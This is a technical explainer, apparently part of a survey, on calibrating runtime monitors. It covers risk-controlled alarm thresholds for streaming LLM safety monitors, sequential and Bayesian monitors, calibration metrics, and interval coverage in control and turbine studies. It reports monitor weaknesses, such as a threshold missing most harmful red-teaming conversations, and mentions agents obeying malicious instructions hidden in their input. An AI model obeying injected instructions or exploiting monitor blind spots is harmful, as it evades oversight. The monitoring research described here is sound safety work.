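A language model generates its answer piece by piece, so a monitor can stop a bad answer before it is complete. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple monitor of this kind. A second model, the scoring model, takes the text so far and outputs the probability that it is safe, where "safe" means whatever the designers want to check, such as a correct solution or a harmless reply. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this score drops below a fixed threshold. The system can then stop the answer, consult a stronger model or ask a human. The score does not estimate perturbation robustness or the satisfaction margin.

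Schirmer and colleagues set the threshold using risk control, which uses labelled calibration data to keep a specified error rate below a limit. Risk control extends conformal prediction's ranking argument from coverage to other kinds of error.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the designers want to limit the false alarm rate, defined here as the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm at any point.

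1. Collect complete outputs, label each one as safe or unsafe, and keep the $n$ safe ones.
2. Score each output after every step and record its lowest score. A threshold causes a false alarm on that output if the lowest score is below it.
3. For each possible threshold $\lambda$, calculate $\hat R(\lambda)$, the share of the $n$ outputs with a false alarm.
4. Choose the largest $\lambda$ that satisfies

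$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the limit. They take the largest because a higher threshold catches more unsafe outputs.

With $k$ false alarms among the calibration outputs, the left side is $(k+1)/(n+1)$, so the correction adds one output and counts it as a false alarm.

Suppose a monitor is calibrated on 20 safe outputs with a false alarm limit of 20%, and the five smallest of the outputs' lowest scores are 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.40 gives four false alarms, which is 20% of the calibration outputs. But a new safe output's lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks when added to the calibration scores, so it falls below the fifth smallest with probability 5/21, or 24%. A threshold of 0.31 gives three false alarms and lowers this probability to 4/21, or 19%, so the rule selects 0.31.

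This does not limit the miss rate or the share of alarms that are false. To limit the miss rate instead, Schirmer and colleagues use the unsafe calibration outputs and choose the smallest threshold that satisfies the same condition for misses. If the scores of safe and unsafe outputs overlap a lot, no threshold can keep both error rates low.

### On average or with high probability

The 19% is an average over possible calibration sets. For 41% of sets of this size, the chosen threshold would have an actual false alarm rate above 20%.

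Schirmer and colleagues' stricter rule is to use the largest threshold that keeps an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate within the limit. At 95% confidence, at most 5% of calibration sets lead to a threshold whose false alarm rate exceeds the limit. In the example, this rule allows no false alarms among the 20 outputs, so the threshold drops to 0.08 and the monitor misses more unsafe outputs. The difference in the allowed false alarm rate shrinks with more data. With 1,000 safe outputs, the average rule allows 199 false alarms and the stricter one about 175.

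For a 5% limit, the average rule needs at least 19 safe outputs. The stricter rule needs at least 59 at 95% confidence, as Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*.

### Repeated checks

Each check is another chance for a false alarm. If a safe output has a 5% chance of scoring low enough to trigger an alarm at each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $m$ checks is $1 - 0.95^m$. Gao gives 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Scores for successive parts of one text are usually related, so the chance often rises more slowly than this, but a threshold calibrated on single checks still tends to cause too many alarms.

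Risk control accounts for this by using the lowest score of the whole output. Designers still have to decide what counts as one output. Gao considers an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) that may attempt the same task several times. If people handle alarms task by task, calibration should use the lowest score over all attempts at a task.

### Sequential tests

Statisticians developed sequential hypothesis tests for data that arrive over time. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply one to the scores of an agent's successive steps. After step $t$, the test computes

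$$M_t = \frac{p_0(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_1(s_1,\dots,s_t)},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability density of these scores among failed attempts and $p_1$ the density among successful ones. If the attempt is going to succeed, $M_t$ behaves like the gambler's money in the confidence sequences for perturbed inputs. The monitor can therefore warn when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$, or 20 for a 5% limit, however many checks it makes.

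Suppose low scores occur independently at 60% of steps in failed attempts and 20% of steps in successful ones. Each low score then triples $M_t$ and each high score halves it. Three low scores in a row bring $M_t$ to 27, which triggers an alarm. The sequence low, high, low, low brings it to only 13.5, so the monitor does not raise an alarm yet. The simple threshold would raise one at the first low enough score.

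Because the two densities are unknown, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio by training a small classifier for each step. The estimated ratio may not be a martingale, so they also calibrate the alarm level. They record the highest $M_t$ of each successful calibration attempt and choose a level that keeps the false alarm rate within the limit with high probability. This is the stricter form of risk control, applied to $M_t$ instead of the raw score.

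### Mathematics and red teaming

Schirmer and colleagues compared the simple threshold with the sequential test, giving both the same scores and calibration data. In one experiment, two language models attempted problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% right and Mistral-7B got 26%. The scores came from a process reward model, a network trained to rate each step of a solution.

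The other experiments concerned harmful replies. The Anthropic Red Teaming data contain conversations in which people tried to provoke a language model into giving such replies. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored each conversation after every turn. FineHarm consists of single replies, and a small model trained on that dataset scored each one as it unfolded.

False alarm rates stayed within their limits, except on Mistral's solutions, where the sequential test with the uncalibrated alarm level $1/\alpha$ exceeded limits of 5% and 10%. The paper shows its results as curves, but *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate values for a limit of 20%. In the table, "threshold" is the version with the average guarantee, and the alarm time is the share of the output that the language model had produced when the monitor correctly raised an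 alarm.

| Test | Detected, threshold | Detected, sequential test | Alarm time, threshold | Alarm time, sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the simple threshold is competitive with the sequential test. This holds for the first three rows, but on the red-teaming conversations the threshold missed about two thirds of the harmful ones. Flagging 20% of conversations at random would have missed 80%. One possible reason, which the paper lists as a limitation, is that a fixed threshold does not adjust for scores that vary with the step. If safe conversations typically score 0.6 in the first turn and 0.9 later, the threshold has to be below 0.6, so a suspicious score of 0.7 in the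 fifth turn raises no alarm.

The average alarm time also makes a monitor that misses many harmful outputs look better than it is, because the average includes only the outputs it detected. If the threshold catches mainly the blatant cases, its alarms will come early. It would be better to compare the share of all harmful outputs that each monitor has stopped by a given point.

Sadhuka and colleagues found a clear advantage for the sequential test. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, it detected 78% of failed attempts at a false alarm limit of 40%, while a calibrated threshold on the raw score detected 36%. But the actual false alarm rates were 31% and 12% respectively, so the threshold was operating far below its limit, probably because the scoring model wrote its probabilities as text. Such models tend to repeat a few round numbers, and if many outputs share the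 same lowest score, the threshold must flag all of them or none. The sequential test combines several of these scores into a finer scale. It may therefore be worth the extra training when scores are coarse, but add little when they come from a good process reward model.

As with rare driving failures, the share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate. At a false alarm rate of 20% and the detection rates in the table, 71% of the alarms on Claude Haiku 4.5's solutions would be false, compared with 8% of those on Mistral's.

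### Bayesian monitors and their calibration

A Bayesian monitor accounts for the base rate by multiplying the ratio $M_t$ by the prior odds of failure. When $M_t$ reaches 20, the probability of failure is 69% for a model that fails on 10% of problems, like Claude Haiku 4.5, and 98% for one that fails on 74%, like Mistral, but the frequentist alarm goes off in both cases.

Song, Li and Liu (2026) built a monitor on this principle in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*. It treats a solution in progress as being in either a reliable or an unreliable state, and updates the probability of the reliable state after each part of the text. The observations it uses can be scores, phrases in the text or patterns in the language model's activations, the numbers the language model computes internally while processing text. Suppose the probability of the reliable state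 is 0.7 and each state persists with probability 0.9. Before the next observation, the probability becomes $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. If the language model then corrects itself, and self-corrections are three times as common in the unreliable state, the probability drops to 0.39.

Song and colleagues evaluated the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). In nine settings, filtering a single score improved the Brier score by 0.01 to 0.18 compared with a moving average, but in eight of them it ranked solutions worse than the best simpler method. Using groups of similar activations improved the ranking in seven settings, raising the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10, and made it worse in the two hardest comparisons. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to separate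 good solutions from bad ones, so its improvement is only indirect evidence of better calibration. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their model is misspecified, because the filter treats successive observations as separate evidence although they describe overlapping text.

Other researchers add Bayesian uncertainty estimates to probes, which are small models trained on a network's activations. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) replaces a single probe with a distribution over classifiers. This separates model uncertainty from data uncertainty and works with very few examples. The method could suit safety monitoring, where recorded failures are often scarce, but the paper does not use it to raise alarms.

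*Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji, 2025) tests the calibration of a method for predicting whether a language model's multiple-choice answer is correct. The method compares the fit of two sets of Bayesian linear models, one fitted on correct answers and one on wrong answers, that predict each layer's activations from those of the layer before. On four language models, the calibration error of the main Bayesian version was 3.0 to 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.9 to 3.6 for the same method with ordinary regression and 9 to 26 for the language models' own probabilities. After a standard recalibration on labelled data, however, the error of the language models' own probabilities fell to 1.3 to 2.4 points, slightly below that of the recalibrated Bayesian version.

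The Bayesian part could hardly have made a difference here, because the prior has little influence with nearly 100,000 training questions, and every version uses an ordinary logistic regression to produce the final probability. The test also covered only finished answers, so it did not evaluate alarms raised while an answer is being written.

None of these studies compares a Bayesian alarm with a risk-controlled one on the same outputs. The two would not be equivalent even with good calibration, because calibration does not limit the false alarm rate. For example, if 10% of outputs are good, a monitor that gives every output a 10% chance of being good is perfectly calibrated, but a rule that warns whenever this chance is below 20% would flag every good output. When Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated their scores and warned below a probability equal to the desired limit, the false alarm rate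 exceeded that limit. A designer could combine the two methods by using a Bayesian probability as the score and setting its threshold by risk control.

### Dependence on the scoring model

Risk control limits false alarms for any score, even a useless one, but the detection rate depends on how well the score separates safe from unsafe outputs. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the process reward model with the lowest probability Mistral gave to any word fragment in the current step, a score that needs no second model. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, the detection rate fell from over 90% to around 50%.

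A monitor that ranks cases well overall may still fail to detect bad ones when few false alarms are allowed. One of Gao's monitors used activations to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it was reading. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 over single attempts. With its threshold set for a per-task false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but the threshold needed for a low false-alarm rate depends on the few safe cases with the most suspicious scores.

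As with the driving monitors, the score only has to rank outputs, not be a calibrated probability. This helps because safety classifiers are often badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured an average calibration error of 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3, 12.7 for the larger Llama Guard 4 and 19.8 for the smallest version of ShieldGemma, a similar classifier from Google.

### Dependence on correct labels

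The guarantee applies to outputs labelled safe, even if the label is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration outputs labelled safe are harmful and have very low scores. A 10% limit allows 99 false alarms, and the mislabelled outputs account for 50 of them. The resulting threshold flags only about 5% of the outputs that are actually safe, so it is lower than necessary and misses more harmful ones.

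The opposite mistake, labelling safe outputs as harmful, breaks the guarantee. Suppose the labeller makes this mistake on 5% of safe outputs, and the scoring model makes the same mistakes and gives those outputs low scores. They are then missing from the safe calibration set, so in use the monitor flags all such outputs along with 10% of the other safe ones, for a false alarm rate of 14.5%. Shared mistakes are plausible when both the labels and the scores come from language models. In the mathematics experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini labelled outputs by comparing each final answer with a known solution, but there is no known solution to compare against when judging whether an output is harmful.

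In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) depend even more on automatic labels. They trained a monitor to predict, from the first few word fragments of a reply, the probability that the reply will turn out unsafe. To estimate the target probabilities, they had the language model complete each beginning 16 times and a judge model label the results. In one test, their monitor had a calibration error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the strongest existing monitor. But the targets for both training and testing came from the same judge, and the existing monitors had not been trained on its labels. The result therefore shows that the monitor agrees closely with the judge. Any systematic error in the judge's labels would carry over to the monitor without raising its measured calibration error.

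## How the calibration of a monitor is tested

A calibration test compares a monitor's predictions with the actual outcomes. A single outcome can't show whether a predicted probability of 70% was right, so the test pools many predictions with similar probabilities and checks how often the predicted event occurred. For intervals, the test measures coverage, which is the fraction of outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals. The monitors in this section predict whether a system will stay safe or how hot an engine will run, but both tests also work for monitors that estimate perturbation robustness or the satisfaction margin.

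### Calibration error and its conservative form

For a monitor that states the probability of safety, the binned calibration error has a simple formula. If bin $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ statements, with an average of $c_k$, and the system stayed safe on a share $s_k$ of those occasions, the expected calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|c_k - s_k|.$$

The table gives an example with 200 occasions.

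| Average stated probability | Occasions | Actually safe | Error of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 92 (92%) | 3 points too high |
| 75% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 5 points too low |
| 30% | 40 | 18 (45%) | 15 points too low |

The expected calibration error is $0.5 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 15 = 6$ percentage points. Most of it comes from the last two bins, where the system was safer than the monitor predicted, so those errors cause needless caution. The smaller error in the first bin is dangerous because the monitor underestimated the risk there.

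A monitor is conservative if it never overstates safety, meaning that when it states a probability $p$ of safety, the system is safe at least a share $p$ of the time. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) measures departures from this by the largest overstatement in any bin, which is 3 points in the example. This measure is negative if the monitor understates safety in every bin. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) averages the overstatements over all occasions, counting bins without overstatement as zero, which gives 1.5 points.

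Both papers also report AUROC, because neither kind of error is enough to judge a monitor. A monitor that always outputs 0% is perfectly conservative, but it is useless for deciding when to warn, as is one that always outputs the average.

### Combining monitors of a proof's assumptions

Some neural network controllers come with a mathematical proof that the system will stay safe. The proof depends on assumptions about where the system starts, how it moves and how noisy its sensors are. Ruchkin and colleagues estimate the probability that each assumption holds and combine these estimates into a probability that the proof applies. They call this confidence composition.

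1. Divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small cells, and try to prove safety for each cell. The cells where the proof succeeds define the assumptions.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it on held-out data. They use Platt scaling, which stretches and shifts the monitor's log-odds by two fitted numbers.
3. Combine the monitors' outputs with a formula that suits the logic of the proof.

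If the proof needs two assumptions and the monitors give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both hold is the product, 0.72, provided the assumptions are independent and both monitors are calibrated. A weighted average would give about 0.85, which is too high. Squaring the product gives 0.52, which is deliberately cautious. Ruchkin and colleagues also tried logistic regression and a Bayesian estimator, which both learn from records of the two monitors together. The Bayesian estimator starts from a uniform prior and updates its probability at every time step according to how typical the two outputs are of moments when both assumptions hold.

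Multiplying the probabilities that each of two assumptions holds gives a conservative estimate of the probability that both hold when their violations share a cause. The paper states the opposite, that treating the assumptions as independent is conservative unless the violations share a cause. Suppose storms violate both assumptions on 10% of days and nothing else violates either. Both then hold on 90% of days, but the product of the two 90% probabilities is only 81%. If each assumption instead fails on a different 10% of days, both hold on only 80% of days, so the product slightly overstates safety.

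The product of the two monitors' probabilities gives only a weak theoretical guarantee that both assumptions hold. If the product is $x$, each monitor's probability is at least $x$, so with perfect calibration each assumption holds with probability at least $x$. If the assumptions are also independent given the product, both hold with probability at least $x^2$. A product of 50% therefore guarantees only a 25% probability that both hold.

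The step from the assumptions to safety is more reliable, because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold. When they fail, the system may still stay safe by luck, as it did in 18% of such cases in the first case study below. If the assumptions hold with probability 80%, the chance of safety is $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.18$, or about 84%, so a monitor that outputs 80% is slightly conservative.

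### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

The first case study is a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it has to back up the opposite slope to gather speed. It counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 steps. One assumption is that the starting position and the sensor noise stay within certain limits. The monitor for this assumption tracks many possible values of both and gives more weight to those that fit the observations. The other assumption is that the car moves as the model predicts, which fails when the hill is steeper than expected. The monitor for this second assumption tests whether the last six observations are consistent with the model.

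The second is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. In a third of the runs, a fin could get stuck and limit how fast the vehicle turned. The car study had 2,002 runs with 196,449 monitored moments, and the underwater study had 194 runs with 3,880.

The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. Errors are in percentage points, and "overstatement" is the largest in any bin.

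| Monitor | Car: ECE | Car: overstatement | Car: AUROC | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: overstatement | Vehicle: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 28.5 | 45.6 | 0.70 | 11.1 | 31.6 | 0.80 |
| Second assumption only | 24.1 | 43.6 | 0.67 | 23.9 | 31.7 | 0.66 |
| Product | 12.9 | 18.0 | 0.78 | 10.7 | 18.4 | 0.82 |
| Weighted average | 22.3 | 46.7 | 0.74 | 18.8 | 41.7 | 0.81 |
| Product squared | 21.3 | 17.5 | 0.78 | 23.9 | −4.4 | 0.82 |
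| Logistic regression | 12.9 | −1.8 | 0.76 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimator | 32.8 | 57.2 | 0.76 | 14.0 | 22.0 | 0.92 |

Combining the monitors always improved the ranking. According to the abstract, the combined monitors are also better calibrated than the individual ones. This holds for four of the five combined monitors on the car, but for only two of the five on the underwater vehicle, where the product beat the better single monitor by just 0.4 points.

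The Bayesian estimator had by far the best AUROC on the underwater vehicle but the worst calibration on the car, where it overstated safety by 57 points in one bin. It probably became overconfident because it counts the outputs at each time step as new evidence, although successive outputs largely repeat each other.

Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overstating safety. On the underwater vehicle, the product no longer overstated safety in any bin, but its expected calibration error rose from 10.7 to 31.0 points. On the car, the product's largest overstatement fell only from 18.0 to 17.6 points. The second monitor's estimates had become more cautious on average but less cautious at 90% or above, where a system is most likely to rely on them.

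### Conservative monitors for water tanks

Cleaveland and colleagues design their monitor to give conservative probabilities. They divide the system's possible states into cells and build a simplified model of how it moves between them. Where the model leaves open which cell comes next, a model checker uses the worst case. The resulting table lists each cell's lowest probability of staying safe for the next ten steps. Their example has two leaking water tanks that a controller must keep from running empty or overflowing. Filling the table for 51,005 starting situations took about 24 hours on a large server.

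At runtime, the monitor only looks up and averages values from the table. Noisy sensors leave the water level uncertain, so a Bayesian filter assigns a probability to each possible level, and the monitor weights the table's entries by these probabilities. If the filter gives 70% to a level with a safety probability of 0.99 and 30% to one with 0.60, the monitor outputs 0.87. A simpler version looks up only the entry for the filter's average water level.

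Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the weighted version is conservative if the table is conservative and the filter's probability for each state is calibrated. Their proof needs a slightly stronger assumption about calibration, because the probabilities for single states can each be right on average and still be wrong in combination. Even the table's conservatism is hard to prove for the whole system, because the sensor model comes from simulated data.

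Of the 500 tests, each 50 steps long, 74 ended in failure. The weighted version had an expected calibration error of 0.25 points and an average overstatement of 0.09 points. A simpler version that used only the average water level had an error of 1.6 points and an overstatement of 0.8. The paper describes the simpler version as conservative in all its bins, but its overstatement would then be zero, not 0.8. The plots leave out bins with fewer than 50 cases, which may explain some of this discrepancy.

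Such small calibration errors are less impressive when danger is rare. If the ten steps before each failure count as unsafe, only about 3% of moments were unsafe, and a monitor that always output a 97% probability of safety would also have had a calibration error near zero. Its average squared error would have been about 0.029, compared with 0.0275 for the weighted version. The weighted version's AUROC of 0.87 is better evidence for it, because a constant output would score 0.5.

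### Five kinds of interval for an engine's temperature

A hot turbine wears faster, so engineers track its gas temperature to judge an engine's health. In *Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation*, Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of putting a 95% prediction interval around a neural network's estimate of that temperature. They used Rolls-Royce flight records from 122 engines to build the networks and from six to test them.

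- The delta method approximates the network by a straight line near the current input and calculates how uncertainty in the input carries over to the output. The study had no figures for the input uncertainty, so its version uses only the typical error on held-out data and gives every interval the same width.
- Monte Carlo dropout uses the spread of 50 runs.
- A bootstrap normally trains each network on a different random resample of the data. The version here trains all ten networks on the same data, which makes it a deep ensemble.
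- Lower–upper bound estimation trains a network to output the two ends of the interval. The loss adds the interval's width to a penalty for true values that lie outside.
- Mean–variance estimation trains a network to output an estimate and its own error variance, with the same kind of loss as the runway network in the landing system.

Only Monte Carlo dropout is meant to approximate Bayesian inference. The other four are frequentist in that they put no distribution on the weights, though some researchers would count the ensemble as Bayesian. None of the five guarantees coverage, and the study did not test conformal prediction.

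The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how wide the intervals would be if one multiplied all their widths by the same factor to reach exactly 95% coverage. It assumes normally distributed errors.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Width at 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 94% | 32.2 °C | 34 °C |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 70.6 °C | 67 °C |
| Bootstrap | 35% | 6.8 °C | 29 °C |
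| Lower–upper bound | 98% | 39.7 °C | 33 °C |
| Mean–variance | 96% | 37.1 °C | 35 °C |

### Reading coverage together with width

Coverage and interval width need to be judged together. Dropout has about the same coverage as mean–variance estimation, but its intervals are almost twice as wide (71 °C compared with 37 °C), so an operator learns much less from them about whether the turbine is about to exceed a limit. The bootstrap's intervals are by far the narrowest, but they miss the true temperature about two times in three.

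Barry-Straume and colleagues combine coverage and width in a single score, where lower is better. The score equals the width if coverage reaches 95%. Otherwise, the width is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the shortfall. Mean–variance estimation has the best score, 37. The delta method scores 87 because its coverage is one percentage point below the target, which nearly triples its score. Judging by the last column of the table, these two methods and lower–upper bound estimation are practically equal, so the ranking depends mostly on the penalty for low coverage.

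The bootstrap's coverage was probably only 35% because the computation left out the noise in the data. Its networks had the smallest average error, 6.1 °C, but its intervals extend only 3.4 °C to each side. The method described in the paper adds the noise to the disagreement between the networks, which would have made the intervals about 30 °C wide. The low coverage therefore doesn't show that ensembles are unsuitable for prediction intervals.

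An earlier engine study, *A Comparative Study between Bayesian and Frequentist Neural Networks* (Della Libera, 2019), deliberately left out the same noise. It compared three conventional network designs with Bayesian versions on four datasets, predicting how many operating cycles simulated jet engines had left before failure. The Bayesian version had the lower error in 8 of the 12 comparisons, which Della Libera attributes to the prior preventing overfitting.

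The study measured model uncertainty but set data uncertainty to zero and did not test coverage. Its results show that an uncertainty estimate can respond correctly to the amount of training data and still be far too small. When Della Libera cut the training data for one dataset to an eighth, the average variance rose from 11 to 129. On another dataset, however, the best Bayesian network had an average variance of 0.72, while its typical error was 30 cycles. An interval of two standard deviations would extend 1.7 cycles to each side and contain the true value about one time in twenty.

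### Failures that average coverage hides

Intervals with 95% coverage overall can have much lower coverage on the inputs that matter most. Suppose a monitor's intervals contain the true value for 99% of easy inputs, which make up 95% of all inputs, and for 19% of hard inputs, which make up the other 5%. The overall coverage is $0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05 \times 0.19 = 0.95$. If the hard inputs are the ones that lead to accidents, the monitor is almost worthless even though it meets its coverage target exactly.

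The turbine study found a milder case of this. Monte Carlo dropout's intervals contained about 100% of temperatures during climb and cruise but only 53% during takeoff, when conditions change fastest. The intervals were also narrowest during takeoff, at 19 °C, so the estimated uncertainty was lowest in the phase where the intervals were least reliable. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study's figures for the phases don't match its overall figures. For example, dropout's overall width of 71 °C is larger than its width in any phase, which is impossible for an average over those phases. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

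The simplest way to look for such failures is to measure coverage separately for groups of test cases that engineers identified as important in advance, such as flight phases or weather conditions. A tester can also group the cases by interval width, which would reveal a network that is overconfident when it gives narrow intervals. If the tester doesn't know which groups to check, a second model can be trained on half of the test cases to predict the inputs on which the intervals tend to miss. The tester then measures coverage on the cases in the other half where this model predicts the most misses. Using the same cases for both steps would make chance clusters of misses look like real failures.

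All these tests measure averages over groups of inputs. Almost every input to a camera or an engine model is unique, so nobody can count how often an interval would be right for a single input.

### Finding regions where a Bayesian network can be trusted

A hypothesis test can also find regions of the input space where the intervals are reliable. This is useful for a Bayesian neural network, whose credible intervals have no guaranteed coverage but may still be reliable for some inputs. Suppose the network gives 95% credible intervals, and engineers would trust it wherever the actual coverage exceeds 90%.

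1. Divide the inputs into regions without using the test outcomes.
2. In each region, count how many of $n$ independent test cases have a true value outside the credible interval.
3. Calculate the probability of so few misses if the coverage were only 90%.
4. Trust the network in that region if this probability is at most 5%.

A region with no misses needs at least 29 cases to pass, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. But 29 cases are too few for a good test, because a region with 95% true coverage would have no misses only 23% of the time. The test would usually reject a region where the monitor could have been used. With 200 cases, a region passes with up to 12 misses, and one with 95% true coverage passes about 80% of the time.

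The test has to start by assuming that the network is unreliable. If it started by assuming 95% coverage, regions with little data would pass almost automatically. For example, two misses in ten cases mean an observed coverage of 80%, but two or more misses would occur about 9% of the time even if the true coverage were 95%, so the test would not reject the region.

Testing many regions makes false passes more likely. If 20 regions all have a coverage of exactly 90% and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Dividing the 5% by the number of regions keeps this chance to at most 5%, but a region with no misses then needs 57 cases to pass instead of 29. At runtime, the monitor accepts the network's interval when the input lies in a region that passed and otherwise switches to the fallback. A pass applies only to inputs like those in the test, and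 inputs may differ under new conditions.

### How many cases a test needs

A conformal monitor's actual coverage depends on its calibration set. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. Measuring that coverage on 1,000 independent test cases adds random error of about the same size. A measured coverage anywhere between 87.4% and 92.6% is therefore compatible with a method that works as intended. More test cases would reduce the measurement error, but reducing the variation between calibration sets requires more calibration cases.

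Small samples inflate expected calibration error because the formula adds absolute gaps, so random errors in different bins cannot cancel. With 1,000 independent statements spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated monitor would still have an expected calibration error of about 3 percentage points on average. The largest gap in any bin is even more sensitive to chance, so testers should compare both measures with what a perfectly calibrated monitor would score on the same number of cases.

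Estimating the miss rate takes the most data because only failures count towards it. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures, a test needs 299 independent failures with no misses, since $0.99^{299}$ is just below 0.05. If the monitor misses one, the test needs 473 failures. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the 299-failure test only 22% of the time, so an engineer should plan for a larger test.

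If one drive in 1,000 ends in failure, collecting 299 failures takes about 299,000 drives. Simulators can produce failures much faster, but even simulated tests are often too small. The water-tank study had 74 failures, so even if a monitor had warned of every one, the study would have shown only that the monitor's miss rate was below 4%.

### Successive moments of one run

These sample sizes count independent cases, but engineers test most monitors on long recordings. A monitor that is wrong about one camera image in a recording will probably be wrong about the next. If it warns on 299 consecutive images before a crash, it has detected only one failure. Likewise, 1,000 consecutive temperatures inside their intervals may only show that one engine was easy to predict.

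If each of $n$ runs contributes $m$ moments and any two moments in the same run have correlation $\rho$, an average over all of them is about as precise as one over

$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. For 100 runs with 50 moments each and a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 moments are worth about 196 independent cases. With perfect correlation, they are worth only 100, one for each run. Recording more moments per run then adds nothing, while recording more runs always helps.

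This affects how much one can conclude from the confidence-composition experiments. Ruchkin and colleagues tuned each monitor on half of the data and tested it on the other half, which for the underwater vehicle is 1,940 moments, or about 97 runs. If each run counted as one independent case, even a perfectly calibrated monitor would show an expected calibration error of about 10 points by chance. The product's error was 10.7 points and logistic regression's was 7.9. The moments within a run are not perfectly correlated, so the true chance level is lower, but the test may still be too small to tell whether these monitors are miscalibrated. Repeating the random split 20 times doesn't solve the problem because every split uses the same 194 runs.

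Each run also has to stay on one side of the split between tuning and test data. If neighbouring moments of one run fall on both sides, the monitor is tested on cases almost identical to those used to tune it, and its errors look too small. Barry-Straume and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the data from an engine on the same side. Their test still covers only six engines, however many temperatures it contains, and the delta method fell short of its target on at least two of them. If a seventh engine is exchangeable with these six, there is a one-in-seven chance that a method's coverage will be worse on it than on any engine in the test.

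## When deployment differs from the calibration data

Engineers often calibrate a monitor in a simulator or on a test track and then use it somewhere else. The conformal guarantee requires exchangeable data, and a change in weather, traffic or sensors breaks that requirement. A designer can widen the intervals in advance, adjust them as the true outcomes arrive, or rely on a Bayesian uncertainty estimate that should grow on unfamiliar inputs.

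Robust conformal prediction keeps its coverage when the data distribution changes by a limited amount. This sense of "robust" is different from perturbation robustness and from the satisfaction margin, although the conformal monitors in this section do predict the margin.

### How a small shift breaks the guarantee

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a simulated F-16 that has to stay at or above 60 feet. The random noise added to its altitude has a standard deviation of 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in deployment.

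Suppose a monitor predicts a single future altitude and its only errors come from this noise. In the calibration data, the prediction is too high by more than 2.5 feet one time in five, so the monitor subtracts 2.5 feet from each prediction to get a lower bound with 80% coverage. With the stronger noise, coverage falls to 76.5%. The ranking argument no longer works because a new error is now more likely to rank among the largest. More calibration data would not help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the old noise. The miss rate grows proportionally more for stricter bounds. For a bound with 99% coverage, it would rise from 1% to 2.3%.

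In the full experiment, a network predicted the last five time steps of the flight, and the monitor used 2,000 calibration trajectories and a target of 80%. Over 50 repetitions, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target.

A shift does not always make a system less safe. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass for a controller that balances a pole on a cart. Under many of these settings, the motion was very unlike the training data but the pole stayed up. A monitor that warned of every unfamiliar input would have raised many false alarms, so the researchers predict the satisfaction margin instead.

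### Allowing for a limited shift

Robust conformal prediction assumes that the deployment distribution lies within a known distance $\varepsilon$ of the calibration distribution. One such distance is total variation, which for probability densities $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If one drive in ten is replaced by a drive of another kind, the distance is at most 0.1, however unusual the new drives are.

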